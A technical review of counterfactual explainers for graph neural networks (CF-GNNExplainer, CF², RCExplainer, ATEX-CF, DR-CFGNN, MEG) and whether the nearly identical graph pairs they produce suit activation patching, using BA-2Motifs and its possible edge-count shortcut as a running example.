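# Counterfactual explanations of graph neural networks as a source of minimal pairs for activation patching

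## Minimal graph pairs, counterfactual explanations and activation patching

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The nodes may be a molecule's atoms and the edges its bonds, or the nodes may be people and the edges their friendships. Researchers use GNNs in drug discovery and financial decisions, where people have good reason to ask why a network gave its answer.

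A counterfactual explainer searches for the smallest change to a graph that changes the model's prediction. It might, for instance, show a rejected credit applicant which few transactions would have led to an approval. Activation patching copies an internal value from a network's run on one input into its run on another and measures how far the output moves. It depends on minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible apart from the thing under study. Explainers produce pairs of nearly identical graphs that could be used for patching, but they select these pairs by the model's prediction, and a model can predict the right label for the wrong reason.

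### Message passing

A GNN keeps a vector of numbers for every node. At the start, the vector for node $i$ is just the node's features $x_i$ (for an atom, perhaps its element and charge). Each layer then replaces every node's vector with a new one, which combines the old vector with messages from the node's neighbours. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, give the general form of the update:

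$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UP}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\right)\right), \qquad h_i^{(0)} = x_i$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. AGG pools their vectors without regard to order, for example by adding them, and UP merges the result with the node's own vector. The same two functions apply to every node. After $L$ layers, a node's vector can depend only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps of it along the edges.

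For example, if every node starts with the number 1 and AGG is a plain sum, then after one layer the sum of the messages arriving at a node equals its number of neighbours. Adding these sums over the whole graph gives twice the number of edges, because each edge delivers one message in each direction. Even a one-layer GNN can therefore count edges.

In node classification, the network uses each node's final vector to predict a label for that node, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. To do this, it first merges all the node vectors into one, often by summing them, in a step called the readout.

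### The counterfactual objective

Write $f$ for the explained model, meaning the trained GNN whose predictions are under study (some papers call it the oracle). In the standard definition, a counterfactual graph for an input $G$ is a solution $G'$ of

$$\min_{G'} \ \mathrm{dist}(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G)$$

The distance is usually the number of edits, where one edit adds or removes an edge or a node, or changes a label or feature. In node classification, the condition applies to the label of one target node, and the edits are normally in that node's neighbourhood.

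Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, found that many papers never state a formal definition, though the inequality between the two predictions is common ground. They propose a looser condition that also covers models with numerical outputs: the two predictions must lie at least some threshold apart. They also point out that most methods work by minimising a loss, which in their general form is a weighted sum

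$$\alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta \cdot \mathcal{L}_{inst}$$

The first term rewards a change in the prediction and the second penalises distance between the graphs. This objective is easier to optimise than the constrained problem but isn't equivalent to it. The search can settle on a graph that leaves the prediction unchanged if $\beta$ is too large, or include unnecessary edits if $\beta$ is too small.

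Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, add that the edited graph should remain plausible. Their comparison includes a brute-force baseline that tries combinations of up to two edge deletions and two edge additions until the prediction changes. A graph with 25 nodes and 26 edges has about 13 million such combinations. Testing each one requires a run of the model, so much of the work on explainers aims to avoid this search.

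The true label of $G'$ appears nowhere in the objective. Only the model's prediction does.

### Activation patching and the pair it needs

Most of the practical knowledge about activation patching comes from language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among its other names. The standard illustration, from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pairs the clean sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the corrupted sentence "The Colosseum is in".

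1. Run the model on both sentences, and store the internal activations from the clean run.
2. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the activation of one component (the output of one layer, say) with its stored clean value.
3. Measure the output. If the model now answers "Paris" where it had answered "Rome", the component matters for producing the answer.

Patching each component in turn shows where the model handles the information. Researchers often report each result as recovery, the share of the output difference between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch restores.

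The inference depends on the two sentences differing only in the landmark they name. If the second sentence were "The Colosseum was built by", the pair would differ in both the landmark and the question about it. If a patch then changed the output, either difference might be responsible, and the measured effect would not show which. The fixed wording also keeps the positions in the two sentences aligned, so it is clear where to insert a stored value. Graphs have no such order, so patching between them requires a node alignment, a rule for which node of one graph corresponds to which node of the other.

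Instead of searching for a matching sentence, a researcher could add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With noise, the effects of patching showed a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with a swapped landmark. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms by putting it in states that ordinary text would not produce, and they recommend swapping the landmark instead.

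Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer patching in activations from another real input to using zeros or dataset averages, on similar grounds. They also found that methods for locating circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular behaviour, are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs. However, on two small transformers built to run a known algorithm, their own method did poorly with corrupted inputs and recovered one circuit perfectly with zeros. Still, for a network trained on ordinary data, the choice of pair can change which components appear important.

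### Why turn to explainers for graph pairs

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) describe their toolbox as the first attempt, to their knowledge, at automated circuit discovery in GNNs. It uses attribution patching, which approximates the effect of many patches at once from gradients. In a GNN trained to compute shortest paths, they recovered a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240, matching the smallest circuit that theory had predicted.

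He and colleagues keep every node and edge of the clean graph in their corrupted graphs. For the shortest-path network, they set all edge weights to zero and swapped the starting values that mark the source node and the other nodes. They require a corrupted input to align with the clean one and the corruption to target the behaviour of interest. Keeping the edges meets the first requirement but suits the second poorly when the task is purely structural, such as finding bridges (edges whose removal disconnects a graph). For that task, their corruption removes only the position numbers attached to the nodes, although the correct answer depends only on the edges. They mention changing the edges as a possible alternative.

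Someone then has to choose which edges to change. The words to swap in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower are obvious, but the edges to change in a molecule or a social network often aren't. Random edits may leave the output unchanged or produce a graph unlike any in the training data. A counterfactual explainer can choose the edits instead. When it succeeds, it returns a graph that is close to the original but has a different prediction. Patching needs that difference because otherwise there is nothing to restore. If the explainer only adds or removes edges, each node also keeps its identity in both graphs.

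Researchers can choose pairs by the explained model's prediction or by the ground-truth property, which is the fact about the graph that the label is supposed to record, such as whether a molecule contains a certain chemical group. A pair is prediction-flipping if a researcher selects it because the model's prediction differs between its two graphs. Every successful output of a counterfactual explainer gives such a pair. A pair is property-flipping if a researcher builds it so that the ground-truth property differs between the two graphs, whatever the model predicts.

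One pair can meet both descriptions, and the two would never conflict for a model that always predicted from the ground-truth property. But trained models also learn shortcuts, which are other features that correlate with the label in the training data. Two graphs can then differ only in the shortcut and still get different predictions, which raises the question of whether pairs from explainers bias patching results toward the shortcut.

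### The running example: BA-2Motifs

Synthetic data make the distinction concrete because their makers decide what determines the label. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced the BA-2Motifs dataset for testing explanations. Each graph has a random base with one of two motifs (small planted subgraphs) attached, either a "house" or a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label. The base comes from the Barabási–Albert (BA) process, which adds one node at a time and tends to link each new node to nodes that already have many edges.

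The released dataset has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes, and each of the two motifs appears in half of them. According to Villia and colleagues, every node has the same ten features, all equal to 0.1, so a model can tell the graphs apart only by their edges. Graphs with the house motif have label 0 in the 2020 paper but label 1 in the 2026 comparison.

The edge list in *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.motif_generator.house*, from the GNN software library PyTorch Geometric, gives the house five nodes and six edges. Four nodes form a square, and the fifth, the roof, connects to the square's two upper corners. The edge between those corners is the inner edge, shared by the square and the roof's triangle. Deleting this edge leaves a five-node cycle, so the two graphs in the true minimal pair differ by a single edge.

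In the other direction there are five possible edits, because joining any two non-neighbouring nodes of the cycle produces a house. Deleting one of the house's five outer edges gives neither motif, only a triangle or a square with loose ends. Villia and colleagues built a three-class version of the dataset with such broken motifs by removing one motif edge from a third of the graphs. The edge removed from a house should not be the inner one, because that would leave an intact cycle.

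The house motif has six edges and the cycle has five, which creates a possible shortcut. If each new node in the BA process adds one edge, the 20-node base is a tree with 19 edges. One more edge attaches the motif, so house graphs would have 26 edges and cycle graphs 25, and edge count alone would reveal the label. If the classes are equal in size, the average would be 25.5 edges. Villia and colleagues report 25.49, while *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) and *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) both report 25.48.

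These figures fit the pattern well but don't establish it, because an overall average doesn't show how the edges divide between the classes. An average slightly under 25.5 also means that at least a few graphs depart from the pattern, by some ten or twenty edges in total. The table in the 2020 paper is further off, with 51,392 edges, or about 25.7 per graph if it counts each edge in both directions.

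The generating code does not settle the matter either. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.ba2motif_dataset* downloads a finished file and lists about 51 directed edges per graph, with no figure for each class. Its suggested recipe for variations attaches each new node with one edge, but it starts from a 25-node base, so adding a motif gives 30 nodes where the released graphs have 25. The 26-to-25 split is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and anyone who plans to patch on BA-2Motifs should first count the edges in each class, which takes a few lines of code.

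A GNN could exploit such a split. With identical features and summed messages, a house graph would yield 52 messages in total and a cycle graph 50. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports 100% test accuracy for a three-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums messages. One would expect this score whether the model recognises houses or counts edges.

How a network pools messages matters a good deal here. *Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) also reports 100% for a GIN, against 41% for a graph attention network. A likely reason is that attention takes a weighted average of neighbouring vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector, whatever the edges are.

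Dataset designers can guard against counting shortcuts. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) uses graphs with houses and grids, and equalises the average number of nodes between the classes so that counting nodes cannot solve the task. Every graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes, which also rules out counting nodes, but a model could still use the number of edges.

Suppose the split is real and a model has learned only to count edges. Deleting any one of a house graph's 26 edges then changes the prediction and so gives a counterfactual pair. The counterfactual objective ranks all 26 deletions equally because each is a single edit, but only deleting the inner edge turns the house into a cycle. Even that pair changes both the motif and the edge count, so a patching result from it alone could not show which of the two the model had used.

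## Searching over edges: CF-GNNExplainer and its successors

When several edits tie for smallest, as the 26 deletions do for a model that only counts edges, the pair a researcher gets depends on how the explainer searches. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022) presents a gradient-based search that later methods extend or use as a baseline. The method explains node classifications and edits the graph only by deleting edges.

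### How CF-GNNExplainer works

CF-GNNExplainer works only on the target node's neighbourhood, the part of the graph close enough to affect its prediction. The adjacency matrix $A_v$ of this neighbourhood has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The method multiplies $A_v$, entry by entry, by a perturbation matrix $P$ of 0s and 1s:

$$\bar{A}_v = P \odot A_v$$

A 0 in $P$ deletes the edge at that position, and a 1 keeps it. Where $A_v$ has a 0, the product is 0 whatever $P$ contains, so the method cannot add edges. The node features and the model's weights stay fixed.

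Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so it cannot directly adjust a matrix $P$ of 0s and 1s. The search instead adjusts a matrix of real numbers, $\hat{P}$, and derives $P$ from it. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps each entry of $\hat{P}$ to a value between 0 and 1, which then becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every entry of $\hat{P}$ starts at 1, so the search begins with the intact graph. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the search removes an edge once its entry in $\hat{P}$ falls below 0.

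Each iteration has three steps:

1. Derive $P$ from $\hat{P}$ and run the explained model on the edited neighbourhood.
2. If the prediction has changed, count the deleted edges. Keep the edited graph if the count is no higher than the lowest so far.
3. Compute a loss and move $\hat{P}$ a small step in the direction that lowers it. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient here, but minimising the loss requires subtracting it.)

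The loss has the usual prediction and distance terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{dist}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{pred} = -\mathbb{1}[f(v) = f(\bar{v})] \cdot \mathcal{L}_{NLL}(f(v), g(\bar{v}))$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the target node with its edited neighbourhood, and $g$ is the explained model with the mask built in. $\mathcal{L}_{NLL}$ is the negative log of the probability $g$ gives the original class. Because of the minus sign in front of the prediction term, lowering that term lowers this probability. The bracket equals 1 while the predicted class is unchanged and 0 after it flips, which makes the prediction term zero.

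The distance term counts the deleted edges. Once the prediction flips, only this term remains active, and it pushes the search to restore edges. If restoring an edge undoes the flip, the prediction term becomes active again. The record in step 2 keeps the smallest edit that flipped the prediction, even if the search later moves away from it. If a later edit of the same size also flips the prediction, it replaces the earlier one.

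Each of CF-GNNExplainer's $K$ iterations processes a matrix with $N^2$ entries, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood, so the search takes $O(KN^2)$ time. In BA-Shapes, the densest of the original test datasets, the average neighbourhood has about 304 nodes and 1,106 edges. Trying every set of three deletions in a neighbourhood of that size would take about 225 million runs of the model, whereas CF-GNNExplainer used 500 iterations.

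The search saves work but can miss counterfactuals. Lucic and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, with no momentum on two of their three datasets. Under those settings, an edge's gradient must average at least 0.02 over the 500 iterations for its entry to fall from 1 to 0. An edge with a weaker gradient stays in the graph, even if deleting it would have flipped the prediction.

Weak gradients are a particular problem in attention models, as Zhang, Khan and colleagues explain in *ATEX-CF* (2026). During optimisation, the mask acts as a continuous weight on each edge, and in an attention model the gradient for that weight includes the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the edge's share of the attention. If ten neighbours share the attention equally, this factor is 0.09, and the sigmoid multiplies it by another 0.20 at the starting value. Zhang and colleagues describe the optimisation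 as unstable on a graph attention network and a graph transformer, and they give no scores for CF-GNNExplainer on either.

### A worked example

Take a graph convolutional network (GCN) with one layer and a single weight of 1. A GCN adds a self-loop to every node, so each node also receives its own vector. It divides the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, plus one for the self-loop.

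The target node has feature 0 and three neighbours with features 3, 1 and −2. The neighbours have no other edges. The predicted class is the sign of the target's output. The target has $d = 4$ and each neighbour has $d = 2$, so every message is divided by $\sqrt{8}$.

| Graph | Calculation | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3 + 1 − 2)/√8 | 0.71 | positive |
| First edge deleted | (1 − 2)/√6 | −0.41 | negative |
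| Second edge deleted | (3 − 2)/√6 | 0.41 | positive |
| Third edge deleted | (3 + 1)/√6 | 1.63 | positive |

Only the first deletion is a counterfactual. Each deletion also changes the remaining messages, because it lowers the target's $d$ to 3, which reduces the divisor from $\sqrt{8}$ to $\sqrt{6}$. No choice of $P$ removes the self-loops, since $P$ multiplies only $A_v$.

The gradient search selects the same edge. At the start, every edge has a continuous weight of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Reducing the first edge's weight lowers the score at a rate of about 0.91, compared with 0.24 for the second edge, while reducing the third edge's weight raises the score. The prediction term therefore pushes the first edge's entry down fastest, so it crosses 0 before the others, and the search records a counterfactual with one deletion.

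### The original tests

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets. Each is one large graph with many copies of a motif attached to a base, plus random extra edges. The motifs are six-node cycles on a binary tree in Tree-Cycles, three-by-three grids on a binary tree in Tree-Grids, and houses on a Barabási–Albert graph in BA-Shapes. The model being explained, a three-layer GCN with at least 87% test accuracy, predicts whether a node belongs to a motif. In BA-Shapes it also predicts whether the node is at the top, middle or bottom of the house.

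There were four baselines. Random search draws random deletion masks and keeps the smallest one that flips the prediction. RM-1HOP deletes all edges in the target's immediate neighbourhood, and 1HOP deletes all the other edges. The fourth deletes the edges that GNNExplainer ranks as most relevant to the prediction. GNNExplainer needs a preset number of edges, and for the results in the table this was the size of the motif.

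Each cell gives the share of predictions flipped, the average number of edges deleted and the accuracy. Instead of the share flipped, Lucic and colleagues report the share of predictions that stayed the same, which they call "fidelity".

| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grids | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 79% / 2.09 / 94% | 93% / 1.47 / 96% | 61% / 2.39 / 96% |
| Random | 100% / 4.70 / 63% | 100% / 9.06 / 77% | 100% / 503.31 / 17% |
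| 1HOP | 68% / 15.64 / 45% | 68% / 29.30 / 72% | 40% / 504.18 / 18% |
| RM-1HOP | 54% / 2.11 / none | 39% / 2.27 / none | 79% / 10.56 / 99% |
| GNNExplainer | 45% / 6.00 / 46% | 65% / 11.83 / 74% | 18% / 6.00 / 24% |

CF-GNNExplainer deleted fewer than three edges on average on every dataset, with an accuracy of at least 94%, but it found no counterfactual for 39% of the nodes in BA-Shapes. Counterfactuals did exist for those nodes, because random search, which also only deletes edges, found one for every node. CF-GNNExplainer's search therefore missed them, although even the smallest may require deleting many edges.

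The accuracy score covers only nodes that the model originally places in a motif. By the stated definition, a counterfactual is correct if every deleted edge lies inside a motif, even if the deletions don't cover the whole motif. The 72% for 1HOP on Tree-Grids is hard to reconcile with this definition, because 1HOP deletes about 29 edges on average and a grid has only 12. The reported score may instead be the average share of deleted edges that lie in motifs.

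Random search also performs very differently across datasets. It reaches 77% on Tree-Grids, so CF-GNNExplainer's 96% is a modest improvement there. On BA-Shapes, random search reaches only 17%, so the same 96% is much better evidence that CF-GNNExplainer finds the relevant edges.

Accuracy excludes every node that the model places outside the motifs. These nodes are a concern when collecting pairs, because deleting edges cannot put a tree node on a six-node cycle. If a deletion changes a tree node's prediction to "in a motif", the node's ground-truth property stays the same.

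On Tree-Cycles, RM-1HOP flipped 54% of all predictions but found no counterfactual for any motif node. Its flips must therefore have gone from "not in a motif" to "in a motif", for nodes that had just lost all their edges. A patching study on these pairs would examine how the model treats isolated nodes, which has little to do with recognising cycles.

### What deletion alone cannot show

Deleting edges can show which existing edges a prediction depends on, but not which missing edge would have changed it. In BA-2Motifs, for instance, turning a cycle into a house requires adding an edge, so a deletion-only search that starts from a cycle graph can at best break the cycle.

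Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a synthetic loan dataset, in which an applicant needs an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting any of her connections takes her further from approval, whereas adding one would be enough.

They also prove a simple general result. Suppose that all of a node's neighbours support its current class, so that the score for that class is

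$$s(v) = b_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} w_{vu} r_u, \qquad w_{vu} \geq 0, \ r_u \geq 0$$

where $b_v$ comes from the node's own features, $r_u$ is neighbour $u$'s contribution and $w_{vu}$ is its weight. The model predicts the class as long as the score is above 0. If $b_v$ plus the smallest single contribution is positive, then no set of deletions that leaves at least one neighbour can flip the prediction. The lowest possible score is the one with only the weakest neighbour left, and it is still positive. Now suppose that there are enough nodes of other classes, and that connecting any of them to the target lowers the score by at least $\gamma$. Then at most $\lceil s(v)/\gamma \rceil$ additions flip the prediction.

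This formula leaves out the degree normalisation of a real GCN, but the worked example behaves the same way. If the third leaf has feature 2 instead of −2, all the messages are positive, so no deletion can make the score negative. But connecting the target to an isolated node with feature −7 gives $(3 + 1 + 2 - 7)/\sqrt{10} = -0.32$ and flips the class.

It is less clear how often this matters in real data. On Cora, a citation network, Zhang and colleagues ran CF-GNNExplainer on 280 nodes that a two-layer GCN classified correctly, and it found no counterfactual for 226 of them. They take this as support for their theory. But a gradient search can miss a suitable deletion, as it did on BA-Shapes, so at most 226 of the nodes have no counterfactual by deletion. In their main comparison on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 49% of predictions, which suggests that the failure rate also depends on the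 set-up.

A better test keeps the search the same and changes only how much an addition counts toward the edit budget. ATEX-CF, the paper's own method, flipped 69% of predictions on Cora with a budget of five edits when additions and deletions counted equally. When a single addition exceeded the whole budget, the figure fell to 43%.

### Later searches that only delete edges

Two other early methods also allowed only deletions, but each addressed a different weakness. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) objected in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* that a counterfactual explanation often covers only part of the structure behind a prediction. Deleting one edge breaks a cycle, but a reader shown only that edge can't tell that the model responded to a cycle.

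Tan and colleagues' method, CF², looks for a set of edges whose deletion changes the prediction and which is enough on its own to produce the original prediction. The loss penalises the size of the set and weights the first condition by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6, slightly favouring the second.

On Tree-Cycles, 87% of the edges that CF-GNNExplainer selected belonged to the motif, but they made up only 47% of the motif's edges. For CF² the figures were 85% and 74%. CF² explanations were also larger, with 5.8 edges on average compared with 3.4. On a molecule dataset the difference was 15.0 to 7.7. (These are the original figures, and both methods have had a re-test since, in 2026.)

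CF² is the better choice for a reader who wants to see the whole motif, but its extra edges are a drawback for patching. A minimal pair needs only the change that flips the prediction, and removing one edge is enough to break a cycle.

Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) focused more on stability in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*. A search that treats each graph separately can fit noise, so that a tiny change in the input changes the explanation. Their method, RCExplainer, starts from the vectors that the explained model computes for whole graphs after its last convolution layer. It then finds flat boundaries in this vector space that separate large groups of graphs with the same prediction from the rest.

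RCExplainer then trains a small network that takes the vectors of an edge's two end nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. The training objective favors edges that keep the graph on its original side of the boundaries when only they remain, and move it across at least one boundary when they are deleted. Guo and colleagues note that the method does not consider additions or feature changes.

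Once trained, RCExplainer's network explains a new graph in about 0.01 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer on the same molecule dataset. Its explanations also changed less when Bajaj and colleagues added noise to the inputs. This consistency would help a patching study that averages over many pairs, because similar graphs should receive similar edits. But the boundaries come from the explained model, so if that model uses the same shortcut on many graphs, RCExplainer should find that shortcut consistently too.

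### Adding edges found by attack methods

Allowing additions makes the search much larger, because most graphs have far more missing edges than existing ones. ATEX-CF narrows the search using adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a model misclassify an input. It takes candidate additions from an attack called GOttack, which selects nodes by their structural role in the graph, and candidate deletions from the edges near the target.

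Each candidate has a value between −1 and 1, starting at 0. A value above 0.5 adds the edge, a value below −0.5 deletes it, and anything in between does nothing. The search applies only the strongest edits, at most five by default. The loss penalises implausible changes, meaning large jumps in a node's number of neighbours or in how densely those neighbours connect to each other. A final pruning step tries undoing the edits one at a time, starting with the least influential, and drops any that aren't needed to flip the prediction.

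On Cora, ATEX-CF flipped 72% of predictions with 1.63 edits on average, compared with 49% and 1.70 for CF-GNNExplainer. On BA-Shapes, it flipped 83% with 1.24 edits, compared with 64% and 1.33. The attack method contributes a good deal to the flip rate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's candidates with random ones on Cora, the share of predictions flipped fell from 69% to 46%.

These small edits are promising for producing small pairs, but on BA-Shapes, 1.21 of the 1.24 edits per node were additions. If the target belongs to a house, adding an edge leaves all six of the house's edges in place, so most of these pairs probably change the prediction without changing the node's true role.

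That is what one would expect from an attack, which succeeds when the model gets the answer wrong. Lucic and colleagues used their accuracy score to check that their counterfactuals were informative and not adversarial. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect the model's actual behaviour. They judge it by whether the prediction flips, the number of edits and the plausibility of the result, and do not compare the edits with the planted motifs. These criteria are reasonable for explaining a model, but they do not show whether a pair is property-flipping.

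### Weakening one pattern and completing another

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) presents DR-CFGNN, a method that explains graph classifications by deleting and adding edges in separate steps. It chooses which edges to add using link prediction, the task of guessing which edges are missing from a graph.

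The method first runs SubgraphX, an existing explainer, to find the part of the graph that supports the current prediction. It then deletes a few edges from this subgraph, or none. Any deletions weaken the support but may not flip the prediction. A second network scores every missing edge by how likely it would be in a graph of the desired class. The method adds small combinations of high-scoring edges, runs the explained model on each result and keeps the graphs that receive the desired prediction. It ranks these graphs, favouring few edits and a large drop in the model's confidence in the original class.

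The first step might turn a house into a cycle by deleting the inner edge, leaving the second step with nothing to add. For the reverse change, the first step might delete nothing and the second might add a chord.

The network that proposes additions learns from the true labels of the training graphs, which none of the other searches here use. Its suggestions therefore reflect what graphs of a class look like in the data, regardless of what the explained model has learned. This makes property-flipping pairs more likely but doesn't ensure them, because features that merely correlate with the label also influence the suggestions. SubgraphX still selects the edges to delete based on the explained model's behaviour, and that model's predictions still determine which graphs count as successes.

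On BA-2Motifs, the full version of DR-CFGNN found counterfactuals for 93% of graphs with 1.33 edits on average, compared with 79% and 5.06 edits for CF². Villia and colleagues also measure motif proximity, the share of edits that touch at least one motif node, which was 0.90 for the full version and 0.59 for CF². This measure can overstate how often edits disrupt the motif, because it counts an added edge between a motif node and the base even though that edge leaves the motif whole. On two datasets of sentences represented as graphs, which have no known motif, the full version found counterfactuals for only 36% and 42% of inputs.

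Their random baseline, which tries the smallest sets of edits first, gives the most telling result for choosing pairs. It flipped the prediction of a GCN with 98% accuracy on every BA-2Motifs graph with a single edit, and its motif proximity was 0.60. Since each graph had one edit, about 40% of the flips came from an edge that touched no node of the motif. The prediction changed in those pairs even though the planted motif was intact. A search that minimises only the number of edits does not favour the other 60%, where the edge did touch the motif.

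### Why these pairs suit patching

All of these searches leave the set of nodes unchanged. Even a node that loses its last edge keeps its features and its position in the matrix. Each node therefore aligns with itself across the two runs, so a vector stored for node 7 in one run is patched in at node 7, after the same layer, in the other.

CF² can also remove node features, so a researcher who wants pairs that differ only in their edges should turn feature removal off. ATEX-CF can add an edge that brings in a node from outside the target's original neighbourhood. Both runs then have to include that node and its surroundings, and the simplest way to ensure this is to run the model on the full graph each time.

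DR-CFGNN has an optional first step that removes unlikely edges as noise and uses the cleaned graph as the new starting point. On BA-2Motifs this step removed 3.55 edges per graph, which the reported 1.33 edits cannot include. Pairing the final graph with the original input would therefore give nearly five differences instead of the expected one or two, so the final graph should be paired with the cleaned graph. A researcher can also skip the step with almost no loss in performance, since the method then still succeeds on 92% of graphs with 1.34 edits.

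Patching also needs every edge in the final graph to be either present or absent, because the fractional edge weights that appear during optimisation are unlike anything in the training data. CF-GNNExplainer already uses the thresholded graph to check whether the prediction flips. The message along an edited edge still has no counterpart in the other run, and its effects reach more nodes with every layer.

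## Editing molecules atom by atom: MEG

The searches in the previous section keep nearly every node in place and change the edges. For a molecule, that excludes many of the edits a chemist would try first, such as adding a carbon atom. The searches also ignore the rules that determine which molecules can exist. *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals* (Numeroso and Bacciu, 2020) introduced MEG (Molecular Explanation Generator), which edits both atoms and bonds and allows only chemically valid results. The follow-up paper, *MEG* (Numeroso and Bacciu, 2021), gives the complete list of edits and reports new experiments.

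### Why molecules need their own search

Each kind of atom normally forms a limited number of bonds, its valence: four for carbon, one for fluorine. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, reject edge-editing methods such as CF-GNNExplainer for molecules because most edits would violate these limits. *GCFX* (2026) reports such violations in counterfactuals from GCFExplainer, a method that searches through random edits. They include a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon atom with six.

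The objection applies more to additions than to deletions. Chemistry software usually leaves hydrogen atoms out of the graph and treats any unused valence as filled by them, so removing a bond often leaves a valid molecule, or two separate ones. Adding a bond is harder because both atoms need spare valence.

Impossible molecules are a problem for patching too, because a carbon atom with six bonds, like noise added to a sentence, may put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

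### MEG as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. MEG's state is the current candidate molecule, and the search starts from the molecule $m$ whose prediction needs explaining. The agent can:

- add a new atom and bond it to an existing one
- add a bond between two atoms, or strengthen an existing one (from single to double, for example)
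- remove a bond or weaken it
- leave the molecule as it is

MEG discards any action that would break a valence rule. The list has no separate action for removing an atom, but some of the published counterfactuals have lost an atom, presumably because MEG removes any atom that loses its last bond.

After each action, MEG runs the explained model on the new molecule $m'$ and computes a reward. For classification, the reward is

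$$-\alpha \, y_c + (1-\alpha)\, K(m', m)$$

Here $y_c$ is the probability the explained model assigns to the original class, $K$ is the similarity between the two molecules, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Like the weighted losses of other explainers, this reward does not guarantee a change of class. Suppose one edit lowers $y_c$ from 0.70 to 0.10 and has a similarity of 0.76, while another leaves $y_c$ at 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the first edit wins, by 0.33 to 0.13. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the second wins, by 0.62 to 0.59, although it has no effect on the prediction. Anyone collecting pairs therefore has to check the predicted class separately. (The published rewards must use some other scaling, since several are higher than the similarity, which is impossible under this formula.)

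For regression, where the model predicts a number, the reward is

$$\alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(|s_{m'} - s| - |s_m - s|\big)\, |s_{m'} - s_m| + (1-\alpha)\, K(m', m)$$

where $s_m$ and $s_{m'}$ are the predictions for the two molecules and $s$ is the true value for the original. The sign function turns the first term into a penalty if the new prediction is closer to $s$ than the old one was. For the pesticide pentachlorophenol, the true solubility is −4.28 on a logarithmic scale and the model predicted −4.01. An edit that moves the prediction to −6.11 earns $2.10\alpha$. An edit that moves it to −4.50 loses $0.49\alpha$, because −4.50 is nearer the true value. The true solubility of the edited molecule plays no part.

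The agent is a small neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. MEG has to train a new agent for every input, as Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2023) point out in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*. In the 2021 experiments, this training took 3,000 epochs per molecule, although each attempt consisted of a single edit.

A learning agent seems unnecessary for single edits, because a computer can try them all. A molecule with 20 atoms, not counting hydrogen, has 190 pairs of atoms and three possible bond changes for each pair, which makes 570 bond edits before the valence check, plus perhaps a few hundred atom additions. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) follows MEG's general procedure but replaces the agent with a full list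 of valid edits. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for longer sequences of edits, where the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Two measures of similarity

MEG's first measure of similarity compares Morgan fingerprints, which are lists of 0s and 1s recording which small fragments occur in a molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints $a$ and $b$ is

$$T(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - a \cdot b}$$

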